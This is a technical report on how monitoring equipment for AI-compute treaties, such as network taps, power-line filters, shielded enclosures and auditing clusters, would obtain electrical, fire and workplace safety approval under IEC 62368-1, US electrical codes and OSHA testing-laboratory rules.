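# Electrical, Fire and Safety Approval of Treaty Monitoring Devices in AI Data Centres

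## What would be installed and who must approve it

Governments that agree to limit the development or use of artificial intelligence would need a way to check on one another. One proposal is to put monitoring equipment inside AI data centres, which house thousands of specialised processors and their power, cooling and network connections. In this report, the *host* is the state and the company that run the data centre, and the *monitoring party* is the state or international body that relies on the equipment. In the hardest case the two are rivals, and the host has to connect its rival's device to its own power supply and network.

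Even after a treaty is signed, whoever has legal authority over a data centre's electrical and fire safety, often a city or county official, must approve a monitoring device before it is switched on, because the data centre is a workplace with high-current wiring. As with a server, the official will ask which safety standard the device meets, who tested it, and how electricians will wire it. A treaty could exempt the device from local rules, but the operator's staff would still work next to it and the insurer would still carry the fire risk.

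As of early December 2026, no AI agreement in force obliges a state to admit such devices. The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The aims US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave for it include shared practices for testing advanced models and direct warnings of serious incidents, but not inspection (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither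 side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect at most a mechanism for notifying incidents. Inside the United States, the White House has a voluntary accord with six technology companies, but the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) cover auditors, board committees and internal controls and do not mention installed equipment.

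### The proposed equipment

The designs are still on paper. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, sets out a detailed one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It is a working draft that asks engineers for corrections. Devices on the network links would record a short cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of everything that passes in and out of a group of servers. The host would keep the data and send only the hashes to the monitoring party. The monitoring party would later pick some hashes at random, and the host would have to feed the matching data into a sealed-off cluster of computers, which would repeat the computation and report whether it followed the rules. Because the data is not allowed to leave the building, both the recording devices and the cluster would have to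 be inside it.

The simplest component is the optical splitter. A basic one consists of glass fibres whose cores are fused together, so that light entering one strand leaves through two. The splitter needs no electricity, but the network tap behind it does, because it has to turn light into bits before it can compute a hash. Cankaya wants taps with fixed circuits and no software, and pairs them with "active wardens", devices that sit in the link and strip out anything a sender might have hidden in the timing or headers of the traffic. Commercial taps are common. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 tapping and capture devices from the manufacturer Arista in its Frankfurt network. Such products normally reach the market with a safety certification. A tap built specially for a treaty would start without one, and nobody has yet built the hard-wired warden.

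A tap is of little use if data can leave by another path, so MIRI's companion post, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), proposes a second layer of equipment around each group of eight server racks. Radio antennas and acoustic sensors monitor for unexpected signals, and jammers inside the enclosure broadcast noise at the racks. Filters on the power cables pass the mains frequency and block most higher frequencies. The post also suggests a device that feeds noise into the same cables, which would put electronics in contact with high-voltage conductors.

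A sheet-metal enclosure with maintenance doors surrounds all this. Air, water and cables enter through ducts with at least two right-angle bends. MIRI estimates that the enclosure needs 68 square metres of steel one millimetre thick, weighing about 534 kilograms. MIRI also adds metal sheets between the racks, a transparent plastic tank in which the cooling water falls through open air, and a tempered glass plate under each rack that shatters if anyone drills up through the floor.

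The auditing cluster is the largest item. It holds at least three separate sets of computers, one that the host trusts, one that the monitoring party trusts and one that a third party trusts. Cankaya thinks the cluster could be as small as three server racks.

Neither document assesses electrical or fire hazards, and neither gives much information about power. This table's entries on hazards and power are inferences from how each item works.

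| Equipment | Power source | Contact with the host's systems | Plausible hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical splitter | None | The host's fibre links | Weakened or broken link; laser light from an open connector; more plastic cabling to burn |
| Network tap and warden | Mains or the rack's own supply; undecided | Splitter output for the tap; the live link for the warden | Shock or fire from the power supply; lost connection if the warden fails |
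| Radio and acoustic sensors | Small low-voltage supply | Mountings near the racks; an alarm cable | Faulty adapter; cables in walkways |
| Jammers | Mains | The air around the racks | Overheating; exposure of maintenance staff to radio energy or ultrasound |
| Power-line filters | The rack current itself flows through them | In series with the rack's power cables | Heat at full load; capacitors that stay charged after switch-off; current leaking to earth; loss of a rack |
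| Metal enclosure | None | Airflow, coolant pipes, cable routes, sprinklers, smoke detectors | Trapped heat; shielded sprinklers; slower escape; live metal after a fault |
| Auditing cluster | Full rack supply, presumably from the host | Power, cooling, controlled fibre links | Those of any server rack: arcing, fire, coolant leaks |

The filters and the enclosure are a greater concern than the taps. A failed tap may take down one network connection, but the filters carry all the power a rack draws. MIRI counts 64 power cables for each eight-rack unit, so if each cable had its own filter, a site with a hundred such units would have 6,400 filters. Makers currently build such filters to order and largely by hand. MIRI also suggests casting a filter's electronics in clear resin so that inspectors can see tampering, but resin changes how the parts shed heat.

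To stop signals from passing through metal, the post recommends breaking electrical contact between the racks and the enclosure, and calls this trivial. An electrical inspector is unlikely to agree, because electricians normally join exposed metal parts to one another and to earth so that a fault cannot leave a dangerous voltage between two surfaces that a worker might touch at once. Connecting the racks and the enclosure to the same earth restores that protection, but it also restores a metal path that signals could pass through.

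Cankaya lists secure installation and power supply among the open research questions for both the taps and the auditing cluster, and puts a specification for secure setup outside the draft's scope. Power supply is a problem because a host that controls the circuit breaker can switch the tap off. The monitoring party would notice that the hashes had stopped but would not know why, and Cankaya warns that a technical mismatch does not show whether the cause was a fault or an evasion. A backup battery would keep the tap running through a power cut but would bring another fire hazard into the room.

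Distrust also adds to the approval work. Cankaya wants each tap, and each computer in the auditing cluster, to consist ideally of several minimal devices from different supply chains that check one another's results, and a safety laboratory would treat each design as a separate product. The draft still calls for deployment to take only weeks or months and to cost at most 10% as much as the monitored hardware, ideally 1%. MIRI's estimate for the equipment around one eight-rack unit, $35,000 to $150,000, is well under that ceiling at 0.1% to 0.5%, but it covers only materials, not safety testing or electricians' time.

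### Standards, codes, rules and approvals

Four kinds of requirement apply to a network tap, and people outside the trade tend to run them together.

A *product standard* describes how a type of product must be built and tested so that it does not shock or burn anyone or catch fire. The usual one for computing equipment is IEC 62368-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which applies to the tap as it leaves the factory. An *installation code* covers the electrical work in the building, including wire sizes, breaker ratings, earthing and the space in front of a panel. In the United States this is chiefly the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes and which becomes binding where a state or city adopts it. A *workplace rule* requires employers to give staff safe equipment and safe ways of working on it. The Occupational Safety and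 Health Administration (OSHA) writes and enforces most such rules in the United States. A *legal approval* is a decision, by someone with the authority to make it, that particular equipment is acceptable in a particular place.

A tap can satisfy one of these requirements and fail another. A tap that meets the product standard still breaches the installation code if it is connected to an overloaded circuit. An operator who sends an untrained technician to open a live panel breaks a workplace rule, even if the wiring is perfect. An official may also refuse a safe device because its makers provide no evidence that it is safe, which is the most likely problem for an instrument that a foreign government built in small numbers.

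### The people involved

The *manufacturer* might be an ordinary network supplier, a government laboratory or a contractor to either. It normally applies for safety testing, hands over drawings and samples, and lets the testing body visit the factory afterwards. A state agency that builds treaty equipment may not be used to this process.

The *laboratory* examines the product. In the United States, OSHA recognises certain private bodies as nationally recognized testing laboratories (NRTLs), and certification by one of them is among three legal routes to acceptance. A product is *listed* when the testing body includes it in its published list of products that meet a standard and keeps checking the production line. A single unlisted unit can instead undergo *field evaluation*, a safety examination that engineers normally complete on site. Field evaluation could suit an auditing cluster of three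 racks, but repeating it for 6,400 filters would probably be impractical.

The *authority having jurisdiction* (AHJ) is the office or person with the legal power to accept or reject equipment and installations under a code. It may be a city's electrical inspection department or a fire marshal, and a site can have more than one. On government property, it may be an official of the agency that owns the site. AHJs rely heavily on laboratories' marks because they rarely have the means to test a product themselves.

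The *operator* runs the data centre, applies for permits, employs or hires the electricians, and answers to customers if a monitoring device interrupts their service. The *insurer* usually has no legal power to approve anything, but it can refuse to cover the building, raise the premium or require equipment that passes its own tests. Operators may find this pressure harder to ignore than a city official's.

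Two kinds of inspector may ask to open the same cabinet. An electrical inspector works for the authority having jurisdiction (AHJ) and checks whether the installation is safe, while a treaty inspector works for the monitoring party and checks whether the host is cheating. Neither has any reason to accept the other's report in place of their own inspection.

The term "certification" is even more confusing. To a product engineer it means *safety certification*, a testing body's finding that a product meets a published standard. To arms-control specialists it means *host certification*, the process by which the host satisfies itself that a device is safe in its facility and leaks no secrets. A testing laboratory's mark gives the host only part of this assurance, because no safety standard covers hidden transmitters in a power supply. The monitoring party has a matching process, *authentication*,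 by which it satisfies itself that the device is genuine and unaltered and reports correctly. Host certification and authentication conflict because the host wants to take the device apart and the monitoring party wants nobody to touch it.

### The procedure in outline

No one has yet taken an AI monitoring device through the whole approval process. The steps below are a rough outline based on ordinary electrical practice and arms control.

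1. The host and the monitoring party agree on the devices, on who builds them, and on the safety standard, down to the edition, that each must meet.
2. The operator chooses a location, a circuit and a cable route for each device and takes the plan to the AHJ and the insurer. An objection is cheapest before anyone has built anything.
3. The manufacturer submits samples and design documents to a laboratory, which tests them. For devices that the parties need by the thousand the goal is a listing. For a handful of units they may plan on field evaluation.
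4. The host carries out host certification, examining the design and a selection of units for hazards in its own facility and for anything that could leak its secrets.
5. The monitoring party authenticates the units that will go into service and seals them. Steps 4 and 5 have to follow an agreed script, because each side's examination can spoil the other's.
6. The operator obtains the permits, and qualified electricians install the devices while both parties watch.
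7. Engineers from a testing body evaluate any unlisted unit on site. The AHJ then inspects the installation and accepts it, rejects it or orders changes.
8. Both parties switch the device on, confirm that it reports and that the host's own equipment still works, and record serial numbers, circuits and seals.
9. The testing body keeps checking the production of listed devices, and the operator keeps the installation in order. A new power supply, a redesigned circuit board or a move to another rack sends the device back to whichever earlier step the change affects.

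## Choosing the safety standard and testing the device

A laboratory cannot start work on a monitoring device until the parties have chosen a safety standard, because the standard determines the tests and affects the design of the power supply, case and labels. IEC 62368-1 is the clear choice for a network tap or a server. The choice is harder for power sensors, filters and batteries, and a maker who picks the wrong standard for one of them may have to start again.

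### Energy sources and safeguards

To apply IEC 62368-1, an engineer lists every source of energy in the product, such as live conductors, hot surfaces, fan blades, lasers and batteries, and classifies each by what it could do to a body or to nearby fuel. A class 1 source may be noticeable but does not hurt, and is unlikely to ignite anything. A class 2 source hurts without injuring, or may start a fire that spreads only a little. A class 3 source injures, or is likely to start a fire that grows fast. The engineer then places safeguards between the source and the person or fuel, with more of them for the higher classes. Safeguards include insulation, an earthed metal case and flame-resistant plastic. Warning labels and training also count, but the standard gives priority to protection built into the equipment, because that works for everyone.

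The safeguards also depend on who can reach the source. The 2018 edition, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Audio / Video, Information and Communication Technology Equipment* (2020), distinguishes three kinds of people. A skilled person has training or experience in the technology. An instructed person has learned from a skilled person, or works under one, and can recognise and avoid sources that cause pain. Everyone else, including bystanders, is an ordinary person. Ordinary people must not be able to touch bare class 2 or class 3 conductors, except class 2 pins in connectors. Instructed people may have access to class 2 conductors but not to class 3. Skilled people may work near bare class 3 conductors if the designer has placed or guarded the conductors to make accidental contact unlikely.

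A treaty inspector who has not been trained on the tap counts as an ordinary person, even with a doctorate in physics. If inspectors will open the case to look at circuit boards, either the maker must keep everything within their reach at class 1 or the parties must arrange training. That training may not be enough in every country, since Germany recognises instructed and skilled persons only under certain legal conditions and Australia may require a licence.

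The standard is also based on the assumption that nobody creates a hazard on purpose, which is reasonable for an office printer but doubtful between rival states. A tap could pass every test and still contain a part that its maker added to start a fire on command, so the host has to look for sabotage separately during host certification.

### The class limits

The standard classifies electrical energy sources (ES) by their risk of electric shock and power sources (PS) by their risk of fire. A wire that is harmless to touch can still supply enough power to start a fire in the rack.

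| Class | Shock: direct current | Shock: alternating current up to 1 kHz | Fire: power the circuit can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 60 V, or up to 2 mA | Up to 30 V, or up to 0.5 mA | Up to 15 W |
| 2 | Up to 120 V, or up to 25 mA | Up to 50 V, or up to 5 mA | Up to 100 W |
| 3 | Above both class 2 limits | Above both class 2 limits | Above 100 W |

A circuit has to meet only one of the two shock limits, voltage or current, so a high-voltage circuit that can push no more than 2 mA of direct current through a person is still class 1. These limits apply to voltages and currents that last two seconds or longer. The engineer uses the worst value that occurs in normal use, in foreseeable misuse or after a single fault.

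UL Solutions' *IEC 62368-1*, the testing company's page of answers to manufacturers, gives the example of a copper bar that carries 48 V and up to 6,000 A inside a device. At 48 V the bar is class 1 for shock, but it is class 3 for fire because it can deliver 288 kW. Designers can normally deal with fire after a fault either by showing that no single fault will ignite anything or by containing the flames if something ignites. Above 4,000 W the standard allows only containment, so the bar needs a fire enclosure. A monitoring device powered from a bar like this has the same fire class at its input, however little power it uses.

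Capacitors have their own limits, which matter for MIRI's proposed power-line filters. A capacitor of 300 nanofarads or more is class 3 when charged above 120 V. A 230 V mains supply peaks at about 325 V, so a filter with capacitors of that size can still be class 3 after someone unplugs it. The filter needs a resistor or similar part to drain the charge, and the laboratory has to check that the charge drains quickly enough.

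### Normal use, misuse and faults

The contents list of the current edition, IEC's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2023), groups the operating tests under three headings. To test *normal operating conditions*, the laboratory runs the device at its rated load, measures the current it draws and records temperatures inside and out. For *abnormal operating conditions*, it imitates user mistakes, such as covering the ventilation openings, overloading the outputs, or connecting a battery or a direct-current supply the wrong way round. For *single fault conditions*, it deliberately creates a fault, for example by short-circuiting a transistor, disconnecting a capacitor, disabling a thermostat or stalling a fan.

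After a single fault, the device may stop working and may even expose an ordinary person to something painful, but it must not expose anyone to injury. A tap that shuts down whenever a component fails can therefore pass, although the monitoring party would lose its data. UL's version of the standard excludes performance and function, so the parties need their own reliability tests.

A manufacturer may also declare a circuit to be class 3 without measuring it, as long as nobody needs to touch it. This helps a party that wants to limit how much a laboratory probes inside its device, but the circuit needs extra insulation and the fault tests for fire still apply.

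### Editions and American additions

The IEC published the fourth edition in May 2023 and a companion volume explaining its reasoning, IEC's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2025), two years later. The United States and Canada use a joint version with national changes, and its fourth edition, UL's *Audio/Video, Information and Communication Technology Equipment* (2025), came out on 31 July 2025. The older edition loses its standing in Europe on 15 February 2027, and the American changeover would probably happen on the same date, according to UL Solutions' *Certification Impact Analysis* (2023), last revised in 2024. A treaty should therefore name the fourth edition, because a device certified to the third could need a new assessment soon after installation.

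The change most likely to cause problems for a maker of treaty devices concerns components. Until the fourth edition, a power supply certified to the old computer standard, IEC 60950-1, could go into a new product with little further examination. The fourth edition drops that allowance, a change UL Solutions rates as potentially significant. A government laboratory with a stock of power modules it has already studied and trusts may have to test them again. The new edition also covers cooling systems that hold more than a litre of liquid, which would matter for a water-cooled auditing cluster.

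The 2023 edition also assigns a 1,500 V surge to copper Ethernet ports, even those that connect only to cables inside the building. Under the 2018 edition, the laboratory would normally ignore voltage surges on a port if the maker specified that it was for indoor cables only. A tap that sends its hashes over glass fibre avoids the surge requirement.

The American version links product requirements to building codes. The 2025 edition covers equipment that electricians will install under the 2023 National Electrical Code. With the right marking or instructions, it also covers equipment for computer rooms under Article 645 of that code and under NFPA 75, the National Fire Protection Association's standard for protecting information technology equipment. These links affect the rules for cables and network ports. According to UL Solutions' *IEC 62368-1 Knowledge HUB FAQ*, a laboratory may assess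 a connecting cable of up to 3.05 metres as part of the device, but a longer one must meet the rules for building wiring. A network port that powers other equipment through building cables generally needs a label stating its maximum voltage and current, not just "PoE+".

These additions also mean that an IEC certificate alone is not enough for an external power adapter in a product submitted for an American listing. A laboratory must first check the national differences, and the adapter must come under factory follow-up.

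### Which standard for which device

Most of the table follows UL Solutions' *Our Data Center Offerings*, which lists the standards the company applies in data centres. The document assigns servers and network equipment to IEC 62368-1 and advanced metering to UL 61010-1, the American version of the IEC standard for measuring instruments.

| Device | Standard to start from | Point to settle before design |
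|---|---|---|
| Optical splitter | Possibly UL 2404, for optical cable assemblies and connectors | Whether the laboratory treats it as a cable part; it uses no electricity |
| Network tap, warden, auditing server | IEC/UL 62368-1 | Power source; indoor or outdoor cabling |
| Rack or cabinet for these devices | UL 2416 | Whether a case around eight racks is a cabinet or building work |
| Radio and acoustic sensors | IEC/UL 62368-1, if they count as communications equipment | Whether the laboratory sees them as measuring instruments |
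| Jammer | IEC/UL 62368-1 for shock and fire | Separate assessment of human exposure to radio energy |
| Measuring instrument or current clamp | IEC/UL 61010-1 | Where in the building's wiring it will connect |
| Permanent energy monitor | UL 2808 or UL 61010-1 | The laboratory's choice, in writing |
| Power-line filter | UL 1283 is the likely candidate | The laboratory's choice, in writing; rated voltage and current |
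| Battery inside a device | IEC/UL 62368-1, plus a standard for the cells | Flame-resistant enclosure around the cells |
| Battery in a separate cabinet | UL 1973; UL 1989 or UL 9540 may also apply above 1 kWh | Capacity and type of installation |
| Uninterruptible power supply | UL 1778 | Whether it is a separate unit |

The entries for energy monitors and filters are the least certain. UL 2808 covers energy monitoring equipment and UL 1283 covers electromagnetic interference filters, but neither appears in UL Solutions' data-centre list. A maker should not order thousands of filters based only on a standard's title. The jammer needs two assessments because UL's computing standard does not cover exposure to electromagnetic fields. If the auditing cluster were built as a prefabricated module, UL 2755 would apply to the module, and the servers inside would still need IEC 62368-1.

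A power sensor that clamps around a cable in a distribution panel has electronics like those of a tap, so its maker might send it for testing to IEC 62368-1. The laboratory would then treat it as computing equipment. But voltage surges are stronger near the building's incoming supply than at a socket, and IEC 61010 grades measuring circuits by this difference. The sensor would receive a genuine certificate that does not cover its use. An attentive electrical inspector would reject the sensor, and the maker would need new tests and perhaps thicker insulation. If the inspector missed the mismatch, a surge could break through the insulation while an electrician was handling the clamp.

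A small design choice can change which standards apply to a backup battery. A 40 W tap running for 24 hours uses 0.96 kWh, just below the 1 kWh at which extra American standards may apply to stationary batteries. Losses in the power converter would probably push the battery above 1 kWh, and two taps sharing one cabinet certainly would. If the monitoring party needs the tap to survive only a short power cut, an hour's backup inside the case is much easier to approve, although the battery then becomes part of the tap's certification.

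### The 600 V limit and 800 V racks

American codes now cover equipment rated for higher voltages than the product standard does. The National Electrical Code covers information technology equipment rated up to 1,000 V, and NFPA 75 adopted the same figure in its 2024 edition. IEC 62368-1 and its American version apply only to equipment rated up to 600 V, which includes three-phase equipment marked 400/690 V. The 600 V limit applies to the supply voltage, and the standard already covers higher voltages that the equipment generates internally.

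UL Solutions' *NFPA 75-2024* (2024) compares the fire standard with the product standard. The company saw no great difficulty, because almost no computing equipment came close to 600 V. If some did, a laboratory could still use UL 62368-1 by applying clause 4.1.5, which deals with constructions the standard does not specifically cover, and adding checks for the higher supply voltage.

AI data centres have since made the exception less rare. Operators are moving power conversion out of the racks to make room for processors, and distribution voltages have risen to about 800 V direct current. In January 2026, UL Solutions (2026) warned that many local codes and inspectors were not ready for the hazards. It is leading a review of the gaps with the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, and the equipment makers ABB and Eaton. They expect to identify dozens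 of standards that need updating, for switchgear, panelboards, busbars, cables and overcurrent protection. The announcement gives no completion date. In the meantime, a laboratory that uses clause 4.1.5 has to work out the additional checks itself.

UL Solutions' *Power distribution infrastructure and data centers* (2026) describes the industry's planned move from 480 V alternating current to 800 V and then 1,500 V direct current, with power per rack rising from 10 kW to 1,000 kW. At 1,500 V the equipment would also be above the 1,000 V in NFPA 75.

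An 800 V supply has little effect on a tap that receives 12 V, as long as a certified converter stands between the tap and the rack's supply. It is a problem for filters and power sensors, since MIRI's filters sit in the supply line itself. 800 V is more than six times the class 2 limit, and a filter designed around the mains frequency does not suit direct current. Someone would have to design a new filter and persuade a laboratory to test it above the standard's stated range.

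Power sensors could go on the 480 V side, before the conversion to direct current, where existing standards apply. The monitoring party would lose some detail, because one converter may feed several racks. That loss seems acceptable while the standards for the direct-current side are unsettled, unless the treaty depends on power readings for individual racks.

### A worked example: one tap, two power supplies

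One example is a tap that draws 40 W at 12 V, or about 3.3 A. It sits in a rack, connects to the network only through optical fibre, and has a small fan and no battery. A separate, already certified adapter supplies the 12 V in one version, while in the other the mains cable goes straight into the tap's case.

With the external adapter, the tap is class 1 for shock because its 12 V supply is far below the 60 V limit. It is also below 15 V, the most that the strictest wiring rules in IEEE 802's *ES1, LPS and SELV voltage and source requirements summary* allow in locations that are not dry. The laboratory still checks the internal converters that reduce 12 V to the lower voltages the chips need, since switching circuits can generate voltages higher than their input. UL Solutions does not expect this to be a problem in most small converters, such as those running from 5 V.

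The fire class depends more on the adapter than on the tap. If the adapter cannot deliver more than 100 W even when something fails, the tap's circuits are class 2. A spare 150 W adapter could make them class 3, although the tap would still draw only 40 W. The parties should therefore specify the adapter as a *limited power source*, the standard's term for a supply with capped voltage, current and power.

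The adapter then provides the main protection against shock, with double or reinforced insulation between the mains and the 12 V output. In the tap, a class 2 circuit needs no fire enclosure if the materials around the components resist flame or the designer keeps combustible material away from parts that could ignite. The maker also has to guard the fan, keep the case cool enough to touch and limit the laser light at the fibre connectors. The laboratory measures input current and temperatures, blocks the vents, stalls the fan, short-circuits selected components and tests the strength of the case. A sealed, tamper-resistant case has no vents to block, but it has to shed 40 W of heat through its walls, so the ordinary temperature test becomes the hardest to pass.

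With a direct mains connection, the input is class 3 for both shock and fire, whether the supply is 120 V or 230 V. An ordinary 120 V, 15 A circuit can deliver 1,800 W. A 208 V, 30 A circuit of the kind that feeds racks can deliver 6,240 W, and if the laboratory calculates available power from the breaker rating, this is above the 4,000 W at which containment becomes compulsory. The tap now needs:

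- double or reinforced insulation between the mains and every low-voltage circuit that people can touch
- a reliable earth connection, if the case is metal
- a fuse and a means of disconnection
- a fire enclosure with restricted openings
- a way to drain the input capacitors after someone pulls the plug

A test report on a TDK-Lambda mains power supply shows what this adds, including a high-voltage test of the insulation, a check on capacitor discharge, measurements of working voltage and of current in the earth conductor, and abnormal and single-fault tests. The tap's maker would also have to show that the gaps and creepage distances, the shortest paths through air and along surfaces between live and touchable parts, are large enough. There are more fault tests too. UL Solutions' engineers discuss a chip that combines a control circuit with a mains-side switch. Its internal insulation may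 be good enough to make a short-circuit test for shock unnecessary, but the laboratory may still need that test for fire if the designer relies on preventing ignition.

The standard's tests damage equipment, and the number of samples needed varies by product. The figures here are planning estimates, which the maker should confirm with its laboratory.

| Use of the sample | External adapter | Direct mains |
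|---|---|---|
| Temperature tests, with sensors fixed inside | 1 | 1 |
| Insulation tests after exposure to humidity | 0 | 1 |
| Deliberate faults | 1 | 3 |
| Force, impact and label tests | 1 | 1 |
| Untouched reference unit | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |

The mains version needs more units for the fault tests because a short circuit on the mains side can destroy much of the device at once. If each tap consists of three devices from different supply chains, as Cankaya's proposal might require, the totals become 12 and 21. None of these units should go into service afterwards, except perhaps the reference, so the parties have to budget for them separately from any units they take apart to look for tampering.

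For an AI treaty, the external adapter is the better choice. It keeps dangerous voltages out of the device that the host distrusts most, and the host can buy it from a supplier it knows. The monitoring party has reason to object, because an adapter under the host's control could measure small changes in the tap's power use and perhaps learn something about its cryptographic keys. Filtering inside the tap can reduce that risk without bringing mains voltage into the case. If the two sides cannot agree on an adapter, the maker could put a certified power module inside the tap. This would avoid much of the testing on the mains circuit, but the tap would still have a class 3 input and need a fire enclosure and most of the extra paperwork.

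## Getting approval in the United States

In the United States, approval depends on who certifies a device as well as how it performs. If the 40 W tap had passed every test in IEC 62368-1 only at its maker's own laboratory, a private data centre in Texas that plugged it in would still be breaking federal workplace rules.

### What OSHA counts as approved

The legal test is in two passages of federal regulations, both in the Code of Federal Regulations extract *OSHA Accepted* (2014). Section 1910.303(a) allows electrical equipment in a workplace only if it is "approved", and section 1910.399 defines the word. Equipment qualifies in any of three ways:

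- *Certification.* An NRTL has accepted, certified, listed or labelled the equipment, or has otherwise determined that it is safe.
- *Public inspection.* No NRTL deals with that kind of equipment, and another federal agency, or a state or local authority that enforces the workplace safety provisions of the National Electrical Code, has inspected or tested it and found that it complies.
- *Custom manufacture.* The maker designed and built the equipment for a particular customer and determined from test data that it is safe. The employer keeps the data and shows it to OSHA on request.

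These duties fall on the employer, so if OSHA found an unapproved tap in a rack, it would take action against the operator whose technicians work beside it, not the foreign government that built it. An operator therefore has its own reason to refuse an unapproved device, even if the US government has promised to admit it.

As well as approval, OSHA requires electrical equipment to be free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure staff. A listing is one kind of evidence that equipment suits its purpose. *Electrical Product Listing*, an article in the trade magazine EC&M, notes that the rule uses "may", not "shall", when it refers to listing as evidence. In a letter to an electricity company, OSHA (1993) said that staff must use approved equipment in the way its approval allows, and that nobody may use hazardous equipment even if it needs no approval. For example, if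 a laboratory has certified a tap with a 12 V adapter, a technician who wires it to a 48 V busbar is using it outside its approval.

### A foreign-built device under each test

Certification depends on which laboratory examined a device, not on where the device comes from. OSHA recognises each NRTL for particular standards at particular sites, so the parties should check that a laboratory's recognition covers UL 62368-1 before they send it samples. Under OSHA's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, an NRTL must also be completely independent of the manufacturers whose products it tests, so a government laboratory that builds the tap cannot certify it.

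The maker cannot rely on the tap's resemblance to an approved product. In a 1993 letter about air-monitoring instruments, OSHA said that if ten models of a kind exist and an NRTL has certified one, only that one is approved. A treaty tap that copies the circuit of a listed commercial tap would still need its own certification.

NRTLs can be foreign, and the Canadian Standards Association had just become the first when OSHA wrote that letter. When an applicant is based abroad, OSHA considers whether its home country gives American laboratories similar access. Two rival states could therefore choose an NRTL from a third country, so that neither the host nor the monitoring party has to rely on the other's laboratory.

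Founding a new treaty laboratory and having OSHA recognise it would take much longer. According to OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2019), OSHA reviews the applicant's documents, normally visits for two or three days, and gives the applicant 90 days to answer any findings. It must then publish a preliminary finding and allow at least 30 days for public comment. OSHA estimates that the paperwork for a first application takes 160 hours on average.

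Public inspection is available only for kinds of equipment that no NRTL handles. Network taps are computing equipment, which NRTLs routinely certify, so a tap could not use this route even if no laboratory had seen that model. The best candidate is a power-line filter for an 800 V direct-current rack, which is outside the range of the usual product standard. But if one NRTL were willing to assess it under clause 4.1.5, the filter would probably no longer qualify. The inspecting body must also be American, which excludes an international inspectorate or a foreign ministry. The permitted bodies include "another federal agency", so the US government could assign one if it wanted a filter installed.

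The custom-made test will appeal most to a treaty's drafters, because the maker's own data is enough and no outside laboratory has to see the design. But a device made only for a treaty may not qualify, because OSHA interprets the term narrowly. In reply to a code official at a state college in New York, OSHA (2013) said it covers a one-of-a-kind item for a specific customer and excludes equipment that a maker builds repeatedly as orders come in from several customers. OSHA also quoted its earlier remark that custom-made equipment is very rare.

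Two hundred identical taps for data centres that belong to several companies look like repeat production. A lawyer could argue that the monitoring party is the only customer, but this is weak because the employers who must keep the test data are the operators, and several of them would be using the same product. The 2013 letter does not deal with a large order from a single buyer. A single auditing cluster designed for one building has a much better claim to being custom-made.

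Even there, the exemption would have drawbacks. The operator's staff would depend on safety tests that a rival government ran on its own device. The monitoring party would have to give the operator the test data, which may reveal how the circuits behave under fault, and the operator would have to show the data to OSHA. The custom-made route makes sense only if an independent laboratory has also witnessed the tests, and that laboratory could probably issue a field label.

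### What the electrical code asks of the local official

The National Electrical Code has a similar rule, but the authority having jurisdiction (AHJ) makes the decision. Section 110.2 makes conductors and equipment acceptable only if they are approved, which the code defines as acceptable to the AHJ. Section 110.3 lists points for the AHJ to consider, including strength, insulation, heating and suitability for the intended use. It also requires electricians to install listed equipment according to the instructions that come with the listing.

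The AHJ can therefore accept an unlisted tap on other evidence or ask for more evidence, which is discretion an OSHA inspector lacks. A listing is the easiest evidence to accept because the AHJ's inspector can then focus on the wiring without examining the inside of the case, a considerable advantage for a sealed device.

An AHJ's acceptance does not bind OSHA. OSHA also told the New York official that a field inspection body that is not an NRTL cannot make equipment acceptable when an NRTL is willing to do the same work. Even if a city accepted such a body's report, the operator would still be in breach of section 1910.303(a).

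The identity of the AHJ depends on who owns the site:

- *Private site.* The AHJ is usually local, but state rules matter too. Some states enforce their own workplace safety programmes in place of OSHA's. They may recognise laboratories of their own, but that recognition stops at the state border. Where their requirements match the federal ones, they must accept certificates from federally recognised NRTLs.
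- *State site.* The institution may employ its own AHJ. The official who wrote to OSHA in 2013 held that post at a college of the State University of New York. Federal OSHA does not cover state and local government staff, although New York has an OSHA-approved programme that does.
- *Federal site.* The AHJ may work for the contractor that runs the site instead of the agency that owns it.

An operator should ask each AHJ in writing which edition of the code applies, which laboratories it accepts, and whether it will accept a field evaluation. The answers can differ between two sites of the same company.

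### Listing, from contract to factory visits

OSHA's 2019 guidelines set minimum conditions for NRTLs, and most of the process follows from them.

1. *Contract.* The maker agrees to submit products, to let the laboratory take samples from production or stock, and to admit its inspectors to the factory without notice. It undertakes to build every unit to the same specification as the approved sample and to control the release of any changed version.
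2. *Testing.* The laboratory records how the product meets each section of the standard and gives a reason for every section it leaves out. It may accept test data from an outside laboratory, or have its own staff watch the tests there, if it has qualified that laboratory and checks it again every year.
3. *Use of an international report.* The maker may already have a report under the CB scheme, in which certification bodies in different countries accept one another's test results. The NRTL can build on the report, but it must examine a representative sample by hand and confirm that the testing covered the American national differences.
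4. *Correction of failures.* The laboratory tells the maker what failed. It may not take part in the redesign, because it would then be judging its own work.
5. *First factory visit.* Before any unit reaches a customer, an inspector visits the factory. The laboratory can skip this visit if it already inspects the factory for other products.
6. *Authorisation.* The laboratory lets the maker apply its mark to each unit and adds the product to its directory. Its file records the factory, the ratings, the critical components and any limits on use.
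7. *Continuing visits.* The laboratory visits the factory at least four times a year. It can reduce this to two if the maker has demonstrated good quality control and there is no evidence of unsafe production or misuse of the mark. At least once every two years an inspector examines a sample of each product in production.

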